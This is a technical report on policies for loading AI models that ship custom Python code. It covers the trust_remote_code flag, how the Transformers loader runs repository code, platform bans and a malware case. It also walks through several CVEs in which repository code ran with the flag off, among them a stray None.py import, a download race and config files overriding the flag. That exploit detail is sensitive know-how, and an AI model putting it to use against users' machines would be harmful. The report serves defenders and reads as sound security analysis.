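# Organizational policies for AI models that need custom Python code to run

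## Why some models ship with code, and when that code runs

Developers can share an AI model by uploading it to a model hub, a public site where anyone may publish models. Users download the model as a repository, a folder that contains the trained weights, some settings files and usually a page of documentation. Most repositories contain nothing else, but some also include Python files that the user's computer has to run before the model will load. Organizations that use such models need a rule about whose Python they will run and on what conditions. The possible rules differ a good deal in the burden they impose, mostly reviewers' time and weeks of waiting for a new model. Judging them requires some knowledge of why the code exists and when it runs.

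The company Hugging Face owns the largest model hub discussed in this report. The hub held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, an open-source Python library that downloads and loads models from the hub.

### Weights, configuration and modeling code

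A working model needs weights, a configuration and modeling code. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and a saved set of them is a checkpoint. The configuration is a short text file, `config.json`, that lists sizes and options such as the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the activation function. The modeling code is Python that uses those settings to build the layers and defines the arithmetic inside each one. Hugging Face's *Loading models* illustrates the difference between an architecture and a checkpoint with BERT, an older language model. BERT is the architecture, and `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` is one checkpoint for it. A model built from the architecture without a checkpoint has random weights.

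A model with a familiar architecture does not need to ship with modeling code, because the user already has that code in the Transformers library. This is called native support, and every checkpoint of that architecture uses the same code. For a new architecture, the user's machine has no such code, and the configuration file cannot replace it.

Position encoding shows why. The attention mechanism in a language model compares a "query" vector for one token with "key" vectors for others, and this comparison alone ignores word order. Rotary position embedding adds the order by rotating the query at position $m$ through an angle $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ through $n\theta$, so that their dot product depends on the distance $m-n$. In practice, it splits each vector into pairs of numbers and uses a different $\theta$ for each pair. An author can adjust this method in `config.json`.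 Hugging Face's *Utilities for Rotary Embedding* lists six permitted types, along with numerical settings such as a scaling factor. A factor of 8 generally lets a model handle texts eight times as long as those in its original training. A model like Gemma 3 can also use different types in different layers.

But each of the six names refers to a function already in the library. If a team invents a seventh method, adding its name to the file won't work, because the library has no function for it. The configuration can only select existing calculations and set their numbers. The same limit applies to a new attention pattern or an unusual way of preparing the input, so the team ships Python along with the weights. Otherwise, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand, which Siddiq and colleagues call impractical at scale.

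### Which files count

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* demonstrates the process with an image classifier. The model author writes one Python file for the configuration class and one for the model, and registers both classes. When the author saves the model, Transformers copies the Python files next to the weights and adds an `auto_map` entry to `config.json`. This entry links a generic class name, such as `AutoModel`, to a file and class in the repository, such as `modeling_resnet.ResnetModel`. The file and class can also be preceded by another repository's name and two hyphens. The Python then comes from that repository, so a folder with no code can still cause code to run.

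Modeling code that a loading library fetches and executes in this way is remote code. It covers more than the model class:

- Modeling files (`modeling_*.py`) define the layers.
- Configuration files (`configuration_*.py`) are Python, unlike `config.json`, and easy to overlook for that reason.
- Tokenizer files turn text into tokens. They load through `auto_map` too; a commit of January 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix tokenizer auto_map being ignored for custom models*, repaired a bug that had made the library skip them.
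- Processor files prepare images, sound or mixed input. One example is `processing_kosmos2.py`, which xugy07, in *"Better to use explicit classes if local code works" not working*, wanted to load from disk instead of from the hub.
- A generation file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, replaces the loop that picks the next token.

Transformers finds the generation file by its fixed path rather than through `auto_map`. Hugging Face's *Generation strategies* explains that a user can apply the generation method from one repository to a model from another. Any of these files can import other Python files from the same folder, so a reviewer who reads only the file named in `auto_map` may miss some of the code that runs.

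### One call to `from_pretrained`

Users load a model with a single call to `from_pretrained`, giving the name of a repository. In the Transformers source code as of mid-2026, one file then picks the model class (Hugging Face, 2021) and another fetches the Python code (Hugging Face, 2021). The first file's copyright line is dated 2021, but the company has revised the file many times since.

1. The loader downloads `config.json`, or finds it in the local cache, and notes the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the repository. Unless the user asks for a particular version, the loader takes the newest one on the main branch.
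2. It turns the file into a configuration object. If `auto_map` lists a custom configuration class and the user has allowed remote code, the repository's configuration file runs at this point, before anything has happened with the model itself.
3. It looks in `auto_map` for the generic class that the user called. Separately, it checks whether Transformers has its own class for this kind of configuration.
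4. It checks the trust flag, an argument called `trust_remote_code` by which the user permits remote code to run.
5. If the user has given permission, it downloads the Python file that `auto_map` names and scans it for imports. It imports the outside packages on which the file depends, to see whether the user has them, and stops with a suggested `pip install` command if one is missing. It also fetches the neighbouring files that the first file needs.
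6. It copies all of these into a module cache on the user's disk, in a folder named after the repository and the commit.
7. It imports the main file and takes the model class out of it.
8. It builds the model from that class and loads the weights into it.

Inference engines, the programs that serve a model to many users, can load models the same way. vLLM, a widely used engine, has a function that wraps the Transformers loader.

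Step 7 runs the file's code, because Python cannot import a file without running it. The official Python tutorial explains that a module can contain executable statements as well as function definitions, and that Python executes those statements the first time a program imports the module. A class definition is one such statement. Any other statement at the top level of the file also runs during the import, even if nobody ever uses the class or the model then fails to build in step 8.

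The code runs inside the user's Python process, with the user's full privileges. It can read the files that the user can read, including saved passwords and access tokens, and it can open network connections if the user can. After loading, the model class stays in memory, and its code runs again on each input that the model handles.

A safe weight format doesn't stop a model's custom code from running. PyTorch, the framework underneath most of these models, traditionally saved weights in Python's pickle format, which can execute code when a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a short header, so nothing in it can execute, and Transformers uses it where it is available. Safetensors removes that danger from step 8, but remote code runs in steps 2 and 7, so a repository with safe weights can still contain malicious Python.

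Siddiq and colleagues read several hundred developer discussions about trust flags and found many people who mistakenly thought the flag only allowed the library to load metadata. In the 2024 question *How to use this without trust_code=True?*, ambrosemcduffy, who had sensitive in-house data, asked how to avoid the flag. The reply was that the flag does not disclose any data, and that the model needed it only because Transformers did not yet include the model's code. This is correct about the flag, but whether the data stays private depends on what the Python code does when it runs, and the only way to find out is to read the code or confine it.

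### When the library has its own copy

Native support often arrives after a model's release, and the old Python files usually stay in the repository. There are then two versions of the modeling code. The trust flag decides between them, in a way that not everyone would guess. For a repository with a matching `auto_map` entry, the Hugging Face source gives these outcomes:

| Trust flag | Transformers has the architecture | Transformers lacks it |
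|---|---|---|
| Not set | Native code runs | The user gets a yes/no prompt; no answer within 15 seconds means an error |
| `False` | Native code runs | Error |
| `True` | Repository code runs | Repository code runs |

Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* documentation gives the default for `trust_remote_code` as `False` and advises setting it to `True` only for trusted repositories whose code the user has read. In the source code, however, leaving the parameter unset is different from setting it to `False`, and the library prompts the user only when it is unset.

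In the bottom left cell, the flag is on, and Transformers runs the repository's code instead of its own maintained code. The exception is when the user has registered their own class for that configuration, which the loader then uses. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate remote code with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, because its repository includes `configuration_deepseek.py`. Transformers now supports the DeepSeek-V3 architecture on which R1 is built, but somebody who copies an old loading script with `trust_remote_code=True` will still run DeepSeek's Python and is unlikely to notice any benefit.

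Hugging Face's maintainers deliberately let a repository's code take precedence over the library's when the flag is on. Isotr0py (2025) reported a side effect of this in *Avoid overwrite existing local implementation when loading remote custom model*. Isotr0py had loaded an Alibaba text-embedding model with the flag on. Its repository carries its own version of the code for Qwen2, an architecture that Transformers supports. An ordinary Qwen2 model loaded later in the same Python session also used Alibaba's class, even with the flag explicitly set to `False`. A maintainer replied that preferring remote code was expected behaviour, since otherwise nobody could load remote code whose configuration shares a name with a library model, and that users should drop the flag once they no longer need it. The maintainer then agreed that the effect on later loads was a separate problem, and the fix was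 merged on June 5, 2025.

Relying on that fix without testing it would be unwise. In the mid-2026 source, the branch that loads remote code again registers the repository's class for later use, without checking at that point whether a native class exists. Printing the class of a loaded model, as Isotr0py did, shows which class a given version uses.

### How many models need this

The best count of model repositories with custom code comes from Siddiq and colleagues. Of 15 model hubs, they kept the five that were public, let a researcher list every repository, worked with standard loading functions and supported custom code. They counted a repository if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file whose name suggested custom code, such as a Python file with a name starting with `modeling_`.

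| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |

The last two rows are not very informative, because OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so the study included everything on that hub from the start, and PyTorch Hub is built around a Python entry file, `hubconf.py`. The first three rows probably overstate need, because the tag or file name shows that code is present, not that the model still requires it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would be counted. OpenCSG also imported thousands of repositories in bulk from other sites in 2024, so the table may well count the same model more than once.

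Most organizations can't quite ignore custom code, even though only 1.74% of all repositories on Hugging Face include it. Many of those repositories hold variants of earlier models that have been compressed or trained a little further, and a variant of a supported architecture needs no new code. Custom code is more common in new designs. A model with a new architecture lacks native support on its release day unless its developers have worked with the library's maintainers beforehand, and those are often the releases that people most want to try. Among the repositories with custom code, 64.4% are for text generation, the category that includes chatbots and coding models. The next largest group, feature extraction, makes up 13%.

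The timing is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. New repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to 3,405 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and to a peak of 4,898 that April, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the surges to these releases, but they infer this from the dates alone, and many of the new repositories would have been community variants, not new designs. The study also counts repositories, not downloads, so it doesn't measure what share of actual use involves remote code. An organization that wants a particular new model can learn little about it from the average over two million others.

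### How the code could turn hostile

Most remote code does what its author says it does, but Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways a user could end up running code that does something else.

In the first case, an attacker copies a harmless model, changes its Python code and publishes it under a new name as an improved or compatible version. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's account, but the attack works only if a user picks the wrong repository and turns on the flag.

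In the second, users load the intended repository, but an attacker has taken over the trusted publisher's account and uploaded altered code to a model that people already use. Download counts and verification badges don't prevent this, and they may make users more willing to turn the flag on. The loader fetches the newest version by default, so a script that ran safely one day can fetch the altered code the next.

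In the third, the repository stays clean and the attacker changes the files on the way to the user, through a compromised mirror or proxy, or in the cache on disk. For a repository on the hub, the loader checks whether the module cache already holds a copy of the file for that commit. If it does, the loader does not compare the copy with the original, so an altered file will run at the next load without a download that might raise suspicion.

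An author can also cause damage by accident, for example by leaving a password in the code or fetching other files unsafely. Siddiq and colleagues used automated scanners to check the Python for such weaknesses and for malware.

Organizations can choose from four main policies. They can ban the trust flag, so that a model either loads with native code or fails with an error, though software flaws have let code run with the flag off. They can allow remote code but pin it to one exact version by commit hash, so that someone who hijacks the publisher's account can't change what runs. They can vendor the modeling code, which means copying it into their own code base, reviewing it, and maintaining it there. Or they can wait until Transformers or an inference engine supports the architecture natively, then load the weights without any code from the repository. These policies overlap, since an organization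 that bans the flag and still wants a new architecture has to vendor the code or wait.

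## Banning the remote-code flag

A ban on the trust flag is the simplest of the four policies to explain, but it takes some care to word the rule so that it covers every way of turning the flag on. One possible version is:

> This policy requires staff to set `trust_remote_code` to `False` whenever they load a model. The rule applies in Python code, notebooks, command lines, environment variables and container settings, and it also prohibits tools that turn the flag on automatically. The security team may approve an exception for one repository at one commit, for a limited time.

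The first sentence specifies an explicit `False` because leaving the flag unset can bring up a yes/no prompt, and a developer can answer yes. The second lists places because the flag has several names. vLLM takes `--trust-remote-code` on the command line. In *Deploy with SageMaker*, a user of Amazon's machine learning platform turned the flag on through an environment variable, `HF_MODEL_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE`.

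The organization also has to decide where the ban applies. A ban that covers only production servers is less disruptive, but remote code on a researcher's laptop may be able to read access tokens for production systems. A sensible compromise is to ban the flag everywhere and run approved exceptions in isolation.

### Where to enforce the ban

The easiest first step is to search the organization's code for the flag. A case-insensitive text search that treats hyphens as underscores finds all the spellings above in Python files, shell scripts and container build files. It also returns comments and harmless `False` settings, which someone has to filter out.

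A lint rule is more precise because it matches the structure of the code. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) contains a useful precedent. The security firm wrote a rule for Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to find a similar setting in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. NumPy's `allow_pickle` argument permits the library to open pickle data, and the maintainers changed its default to `False` after a vulnerability report in 2019. The Semgrep rule looks for calls to `numpy.load` that pass this argument. A house rule for the trust flag could look like this:

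```yaml
rules:
  - id: trust-remote-code
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Remote code needs an approved exception.
    patterns:
      - pattern: $F(..., trust_remote_code=$VAL, ...)
      - pattern-not: $F(..., trust_remote_code=False, ...)
```

The first pattern matches any function call that passes the flag, whatever its value. The second exempts only a literal `False`, since Python treats many other values as true. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* lists some that look harmless, including the string `"False"` and the comparison `False < 1`. Such deliberate tricks are probably rare. The article also shows Apple and Microsoft turning the flag on in the instructions for their own models, so a new lint rule will mostly catch people who copied an official example.

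Teams that already use Bandit, another Python scanner, still need their own rule against the remote-code flag, because Bandit's *B615* check looks only for Hugging Face downloads that don't name a fixed commit.

Lint rules miss many uses of the flag. A script can read the flag from a settings file and pass it in a dictionary, so its name never appears in the call. Notebooks store their code in JSON, which a Python scanner skips unless it is converted first, and many notebooks never reach the shared code base. The scanner also normally ignores installed packages. LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, had `trust_remote_code=True` written into its own code up to version 0.12.3. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), a vulnerability record published on June 9, 2026, version 0.13.0 fixed this. A developer with an older version could follow the ban and still run remote code. GitLab's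 advisory database rates the flaw as medium, 5.5 out of 10, because the user still has to load a malicious model.

A build check can cover some of this because it examines the finished container, including its packages, environment variables and start command. It can reject an old LMDeploy, for example. IBM's *How to deploy gpt_oss_120b on watsonx.ai as a Custom Foundation Model (CFM)?*, last modified in March 2026, gives instructions for running an open-weight OpenAI model on machines without internet access. The container's start command includes `--trust-remote-code`, which a build check could find but a scan limited to Python files would miss. The expected contents of the model folder include no Python files at the top level, so the flag probably does nothing for this model, but it permits any code that somebody copies into the folder later.

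The build can also test whether a model needs the flag by loading the model once with the flag set to `False` and no network connection. If the model loads and gives sensible answers, the team can delete the flag. This test is more reliable than reading the settings because Hugging Face's higher-level functions don't always pass the flag to the underlying loader, as Siddiq and colleagues found.

At deployment, an admission rule can refuse any request to start a service that contains a forbidden argument. The cloud host Exoscale does this, and its customers see the error "Parameter 'trust-remote-code' is not permitted" along with the model's name. Other platforms let an administrator block models instead of arguments. Microsoft customers can use Azure policies to prevent colleagues from deploying unapproved models, though these stay visible in the catalog. Both kinds of rule apply only to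 what passes through the platform, so they won't stop a training job or a notebook on somebody's laptop. A rule that checks only the request will also miss a flag inside the container's own start command.

Production servers can also run in offline mode, which for Hugging Face's libraries means setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`. The loader then uses only files already on disk, so it can't download code the publisher has since changed, and an `auto_map` entry that names another repository fails unless that repository's code is in the cache. But if the trust flag is on, Python files already in the model folder or the cache still run. IBM's instructions turn on both offline mode and the trust flag, so the container can't fetch new code from the hub but may run any code it has.

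None of these checks helps when a flaw in a library lets code run with the flag off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes such flaws in an image-generation library.

### Published bans and restrictions

Few organizations publish a rule about the remote-code flag. Advice is easier to find. Checkmarx, for example, recommends rejecting any code that uses the flag. The public rules come mainly from platforms that run other people's models on their own machines. Unlike a company choosing models for itself, a platform accepts requests from strangers and loses little by rejecting a model.

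The Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran benchmark tests on publicly submitted models, had the clearest ban. When developers tried to enter variants of Falcon, a prominent open model of 2023 that then needed remote code, the site refused them "for safety reason". A contributor offered a patch in *Allow submitting models with remote code*, but a maintainer turned it down because staff would have had to read the source code of every new model, which would take too long. The contributor suggested a sandbox, an isolated environment. Later, in *Why is "trust_remote_code" not supported?*, Q-bert asked about some models based on Mamba, a newer architecture, and learned that the evaluation cluster had no sandbox yet.

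A leaderboard maintainer told yoonniverse, in *Unable to submit falcon based models*, that Falcon variants would be welcome once a stable release of Transformers included the architecture. The refusal also applied only to automatic submissions, which may explain how Falcon itself reached the top of the rankings while its variants couldn't enter. CombinHorizon discovered, in *Model cannot be submitted to the LLM-V2 leaderboard*, that the second version of the leaderboard kept the check in its submission code. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, but the restriction remains in sites built from its template. One of them, *Demo leaderboard*, still had a notice in July 2026 that it did not support models needing remote code.

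Cloud catalogs vary more. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, offers a selection of Hugging Face models that Microsoft hosts itself. Hugging Face (2026) described the screening on July 7, 2026, when the service was in preview. Reviewers check each repository for custom code, and they fix or exclude any model that would have to run third-party Python at load time. In the same article, Hugging Face promises no remote code "unless rigorously reviewed", which allows exceptions, but it doesn't explain what such a review involves. The collection already has thousands of models, so the rule evidently leaves customers plenty of choice, though they may not find the particular new model they want.

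Google's Model Garden is more permissive. Google blocks models that Hugging Face's scanners classify as unsafe, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Model Garden*. It marks models that are suspicious or might execute remote code and recommends a thorough review, but customers can still deploy them. Google Cloud kept this wording in 2026. Customers who want stricter controls can set an organization policy that allows only models they have vetted.

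Exoscale's *Trusted Model Providers*, updated on October 26, 2026, is the most detailed of the public rules. The company refuses the trust flag unless the model comes from one of 19 approved Hugging Face accounts, including DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and Qwen. To request another provider, a customer opens a support ticket with the model's address, a short description of the intended use and any special software requirements. Exoscale considers security, licensing, operations and compatibility, and may decline. Even an approved provider's model can fail to run if it needs packages that the standard environment lacks.

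This approach takes little work because it needs only one decision per provider. But approving an account name means trusting everything the account publishes, including whatever an attacker might upload after taking it over. One of the 19 is `unsloth`, an account known largely for repackaging other developers' models. Someone else can also register an abandoned name. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes a scenario in which a developer deletes its Hugging Face organization and an attacker registers the same name, then uploads an altered model to the old address. And because `auto_map` can point to another repository, checking the model's own address doesn't establish whose code will run.

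IBM appears to ban the flag in at least one service without announcing it. On April 10, 2026, a customer of its watsonx.ai platform posted the request *Enable secure support for custom Hugging Face models requiring trust_remote_code=True* (2026). The customer wanted to deploy a document-reading model, reportedly much more accurate than the Amazon service their client was using, but the runtime didn't allow the flag, so they asked for a governed way to approve trusted code. The request is listed as "Submitted". IBM's *Planning to deploy a custom foundation model* lists the architectures IBM certifies but doesn't mention the flag, so a customer could meet every published requirement and discover the ban only at deployment. IBM does publish instructions that include the flag in the start command, but they are for customers who run watsonx.ai on their own servers.

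The strictest case is Hugging Face's `datasets` library, which handles data rather than models. It used to let a dataset's author include a Python script that downloaded and prepared the data, and it had its own trust flag. Hugging Face first switched off the online preview for datasets with scripts because people were abusing it, as a staff member explained in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. In 2024 it stopped turning the flag on by default. In July 2025, version 4.0.0 removed support for both the scripts and the flag, so no setting in the current library can restore them.

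The `datasets` library could ban loading scripts because authors can usually convert a dataset once to a plain table format such as Parquet, after which nobody needs the script. A model with a new architecture needs its code every time it runs, so Transformers can't do the same without giving up on new architectures until it supports them natively.

### The privacy-filter malware

A ban on the flag can leave a lot uncovered, as a 2026 malware case shows. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Those numbers were almost certainly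 inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two seemingly auto-generated patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many people the attack affected.

The attacker had copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word, but added instructions to download the whole repository and have users run a file themselves, either `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems. The Python file printed fake training output to pass for an ordinary model loader. In the background it fetched and ran a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, though the theft worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical loader, several of them named after popular models. Hugging Face removed the imitation of Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

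The malware didn't use the `trust_remote_code` flag. It ran because people followed written instructions to run a script, which Python allows without special permission. A company could have searched all its code for the flag, rejected it at deployment and found nothing wrong, while an employee infected a laptop by following the documentation. The case is therefore not evidence that banning the flag would have protected anyone. It is still sometimes relevant to remote code, because an attacker with the same fake popularity could have asked users to turn on the flag.

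An organization can fix this by adding a sentence to the rule above, such as "Do not run any script from a model repository without the same approval, whatever its documentation recommends." The wider rule is harder to enforce because a downloaded script looks like any other Python file. Restricting which programs company laptops can run and which internet addresses they can reach would help.

### Workarounds

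Critics of a ban can argue that people who need a model will find another way to run it, which may be less safe and harder to notice than the flag. Siddiq and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on this, from public discussions about trust flags on GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forums.

The researchers' searches returned over 13,000 GitHub issues and 4,000 proposed code changes, so for those two groups they kept only items with a flag's name in the title. Two of them then judged separately which items were relevant. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A senior colleague settled their disagreements. This left 612 items: 297 proposed code changes, 222 issues, 39 Hugging Face discussions, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. The team read them all and developed categories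 as they went.

Some developers refused to enable the flag because of security worries, company policy or a general distrust of other people's code. Others were willing but couldn't, because their hosting platform restricted remote code or offered no obvious place to set the flag. For example, a user of the search engine OpenSearch asked *How to deploy a Hugging Face model that requires trust_remote_code=True*, and the question closed after 60 days without an answer. Some developers got around the requirement by copying repositories, editing the model files by hand or altering the library itself. Siddiq and colleagues point out that these workarounds create maintenance problems and leave the security of the result uncertain.

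The study shows that developers do use workarounds, but it can't establish how often a ban causes them. It has no comparison with similar organizations that allow the flag, and many of the developers were dealing with technical obstacles rather than a policy. The sample also doesn't include employees who quietly obey or evade a ban.

Not all workarounds are worse than the flag. The removal of dataset scripts is a useful test because the old method stopped working for everyone who upgraded. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user who could no longer load a well-known language dataset was pointed to a converted copy without a script, which is safer than what the user had before, and to an older version of the library. The advice in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* was also to install a version below 4.0.0, and perhaps to downgrade a second Hugging Face library. Downgrading restores the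 scripts but loses later fixes, so the critics are right about that workaround.

Copying a model's code by hand only partly serves the purpose of a ban. When MeanBean-05 asked in *Risks of Remote Code Execution* what the flag could do, the reply suggested using a local copy or a fixed commit so that the code couldn't change unexpectedly. This protects against a hijacked account. But if a developer imports the copied files directly, the flag never appears, so neither a code search nor an admission rule will find it. Unless someone reviews the copy, the organization is still running unknown code and no longer has an easy way to notice.

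The best reply to the objection is to give people a permitted route that is easier than the workaround. Exoscale's support ticket is one, and the watsonx.ai customer was asking IBM for something similar. The standard error message, quoted in *HF Model Deployment Trust Remote Code*, includes advice to read the code and then set the flag "to remove this error". An organization that bans the flag can catch that error and show a link to its exception form instead, but people will go back to editing files if they have to wait a month for an answer.

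Leaving each decision to individual developers isn't safe either. Some developers in the study mistook the flag for a metadata setting, and others confused it with the setting that selects a model's version. Someone who thinks the flag is harmless has no reason to read the code before turning it on. A ban at least forces that person to ask somebody who knows what the flag does.

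## Code that runs although the flag is off

A company can set `trust_remote_code` to `False` everywhere and still run untrusted Python from a model repository, because the setting works only if the library checks it before each import. Between December 2025 and September 2026, researchers published ten flaws in that check in four libraries: Transformers, Diffusers, vLLM and LMDeploy. Nine allowed code from a model repository to run with the flag off, and the tenth allowed a Python file from a repository to be written to the user's disk without permission.

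Public databases identify such flaws by CVE numbers and usually add a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high. All the attacks described here require someone to load a model that the attacker controls or can alter, but the underlying mistakes and their fixes differ.

### The check and the load were separate steps

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. It loads a model as a "pipeline", a Python class that connects the parts, such as the tokenizer and the image decoder. Most pipelines come with the library, but a repository can supply its own in a Python file, and the trust flag is supposed to control whether that file runs. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, followed a call to `from_pretrained` through the versions before 0.38.0:

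1. The library fetched one settings file, `model_index.json`, from the hub.
2. It checked whether this file or the user's own call asked for a custom pipeline. If so, and if the flag was off, it stopped with an error.
3. It downloaded the other files it needed.
4. It read the settings again, this time from the downloaded folder, and worked out which Python file to import, if any.
5. It imported that file and built the pipeline.

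The only check was in step 2, but the library selected what to run in step 4. If step 2 missed custom code that step 4 found, that code ran unchecked.

In CVE-2026-44827, they differed because of a naming mistake. A user can name a custom pipeline in an optional argument, which defaults to `None`. Step 2 correctly treated `None` as meaning no custom pipeline. Step 4 added `.py` to the value without checking it, so it looked in the folder for `None.py` and imported that file if it was there. The user's call was ordinary and the settings file could be too, so the only visible sign of a problem was the `None.py` file.

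CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition. Steps 1 and 3 were separate requests to the hub, and each fetched the newest version unless the user had specified one. If the publisher changed the repository between the two requests, step 2 checked the old settings and step 4 used the new ones. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), a record of the same flaw, gives about 0.5 seconds.

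An attacker cannot use so short a gap to target a chosen company, but a popular model has many downloaders. If $N$ people a day download it for the first time, evenly spread, and the gap lasts $w$ seconds, then one change to the repository affects $Nw/86{,}400$ of them on average. With 10,000 downloads a day and a gap of 0.3 seconds, that is about 0.035 people per change, or one victim for every 29 changes. The flaw scores 7.5, while the other two in Diffusers score 8.8, because the scoring system counts an attack that depends on timing as more complex. There is no gap if the user names an exact commit, loads from a local folder or already has all the files in the cache.

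The last Diffusers number, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants that the GitHub user Vancir reported. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes them:

- The user loads a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. Step 2 looked for the pipeline's code in the first repository's file list and found nothing, and step 5 ran the code from the second.
- The model is in a local folder and the pipeline is on the hub. The library had nothing to download for the model, so it skipped the download function, and the check was inside that function.
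- Everything is in a local folder, including Python files for individual components. The library skipped the check for the same reason.

The last variant affects organizations that download a model, scan it and then load it from disk. This routine is sensible and avoids the race, but before version 0.38.0, the flag did not apply to custom components loaded this way.

Zaban and Shani reported their two flaws on March 19, 2026, and date the release of version 0.38.0 to April 30. It moved the check to the function that fetches each custom Python file for import, whatever the source of the file. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) includes an argument that the naming mistake deserved its own CVE number, since it had a different cause from the misplaced check, but the same change fixed both. This is a good reason to put a check at the last possible step, where it can also catch mistakes that nobody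 has noticed in the earlier ones. (Zaban and Shani found a similar race in Transformers, but it affects only users who have already turned the flag on.)

### Settings files that overruled the user

The `trust_remote_code` flag is supposed to record the user's decision, but CVE-2026-5241 let a repository override it. LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, relies on a second model to find the points, so its configuration contains another configuration. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers read a value for `trust_remote_code` from LightGlue's `config.json` and used it when loading the inner configuration. A user could pass `False`, and the file could still change it to `True` for the inner configuration. The fix, as SentinelOne describes it, removed the field from LightGlue's configuration class, so the file can no longer set the value.

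Databases differ on which versions have this flaw. GitLab lists every version before 5.5.0, with a score of 8.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only version 5.2.0, with a score of 7.7. A scanner that uses OSV's record would pass version 5.3.0, which GitLab lists as vulnerable.

CVE-2026-4372 also starts with a value in `config.json`, but the route from there to running code is longer. It involves kernels, which are small, fast programs for one calculation, such as attention. Transformers can download a kernel from the hub as a Python package if the user has installed an optional add-on called `kernels`. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces how three design choices combined:

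1. When Transformers read `config.json`, it copied almost every entry onto an object in memory. This included internal fields that users were never meant to set.
2. One of these fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the program that calculates attention.
3. If the value looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded the kernel package from that repository and imported it, without checking the trust flag.

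A text file could therefore make the library run Python from somewhere else, even though the model's own folder contained none. The developers had seen part of the danger and removed the internal field when saving a configuration. When reading one, they cleaned a similar field meant for users but not the internal field.

Since version 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, Transformers ignores the internal field, and a related one, when it reads a configuration. It also requires the trust flag for any kernel from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official account for kernels. Pluto Security points out that the first change blocks only the fields that somebody thought to forbid, and would prefer a list of permitted fields. The second change looks sturdier, since it applies at the import regardless of how the kernel's name got there.

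It's hard to say how many people were exposed. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats Pluto Security's count of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions over 27 weeks. But the flaw has no effect without the `kernels` add-on, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security replies that the add-on is common on GPU servers, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials. That may well be right, but 1.7 million is still the more useful number, although it counts downloads rather than machines, and an automated build can download the same package many times a day.

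### Engines that ignored the setting

vLLM leaves remote code off unless the operator asks for it, but it published three flaws in under four months that let the code run anyway.

The first flaw was in the configuration class for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano VL models. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) explains that this class fetched and ran the Python file named in an `auto_map` entry, whatever the flag's value. The entry could name a second repository, so the one the operator had checked might contain nothing suspicious. Version 0.11.1 fixed this. GitHub scored the flaw at 7.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) at 8.8, as Wiz notes.

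The second, CVE-2026-22807, was broader. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) shows that when vLLM looked for the model's class at startup, it passed every `auto_map` entry to a Transformers function that imports the code. The normal Transformers loader checks the flag before calling that function, but vLLM called it directly without checking the flag. The code ran before the server accepted any requests, so an attacker who could influence which model the server loaded didn't need access to the server itself. Version 0.14.0 fixed this in January 2026.

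The third, CVE-2026-27893, was in the files for two architectures, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5, each of which hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` in a call that loads part of the model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists 0.18.0 as the first fixed version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the same hardcoded setting for the same two models, so a company that counts CVE numbers will count this flaw twice. Red Hat considers mainly deployments of those two models at risk. That is true of normal use, but a repository's architecture is set in its own configuration, so an attacker could create a malicious repository that lists either one.

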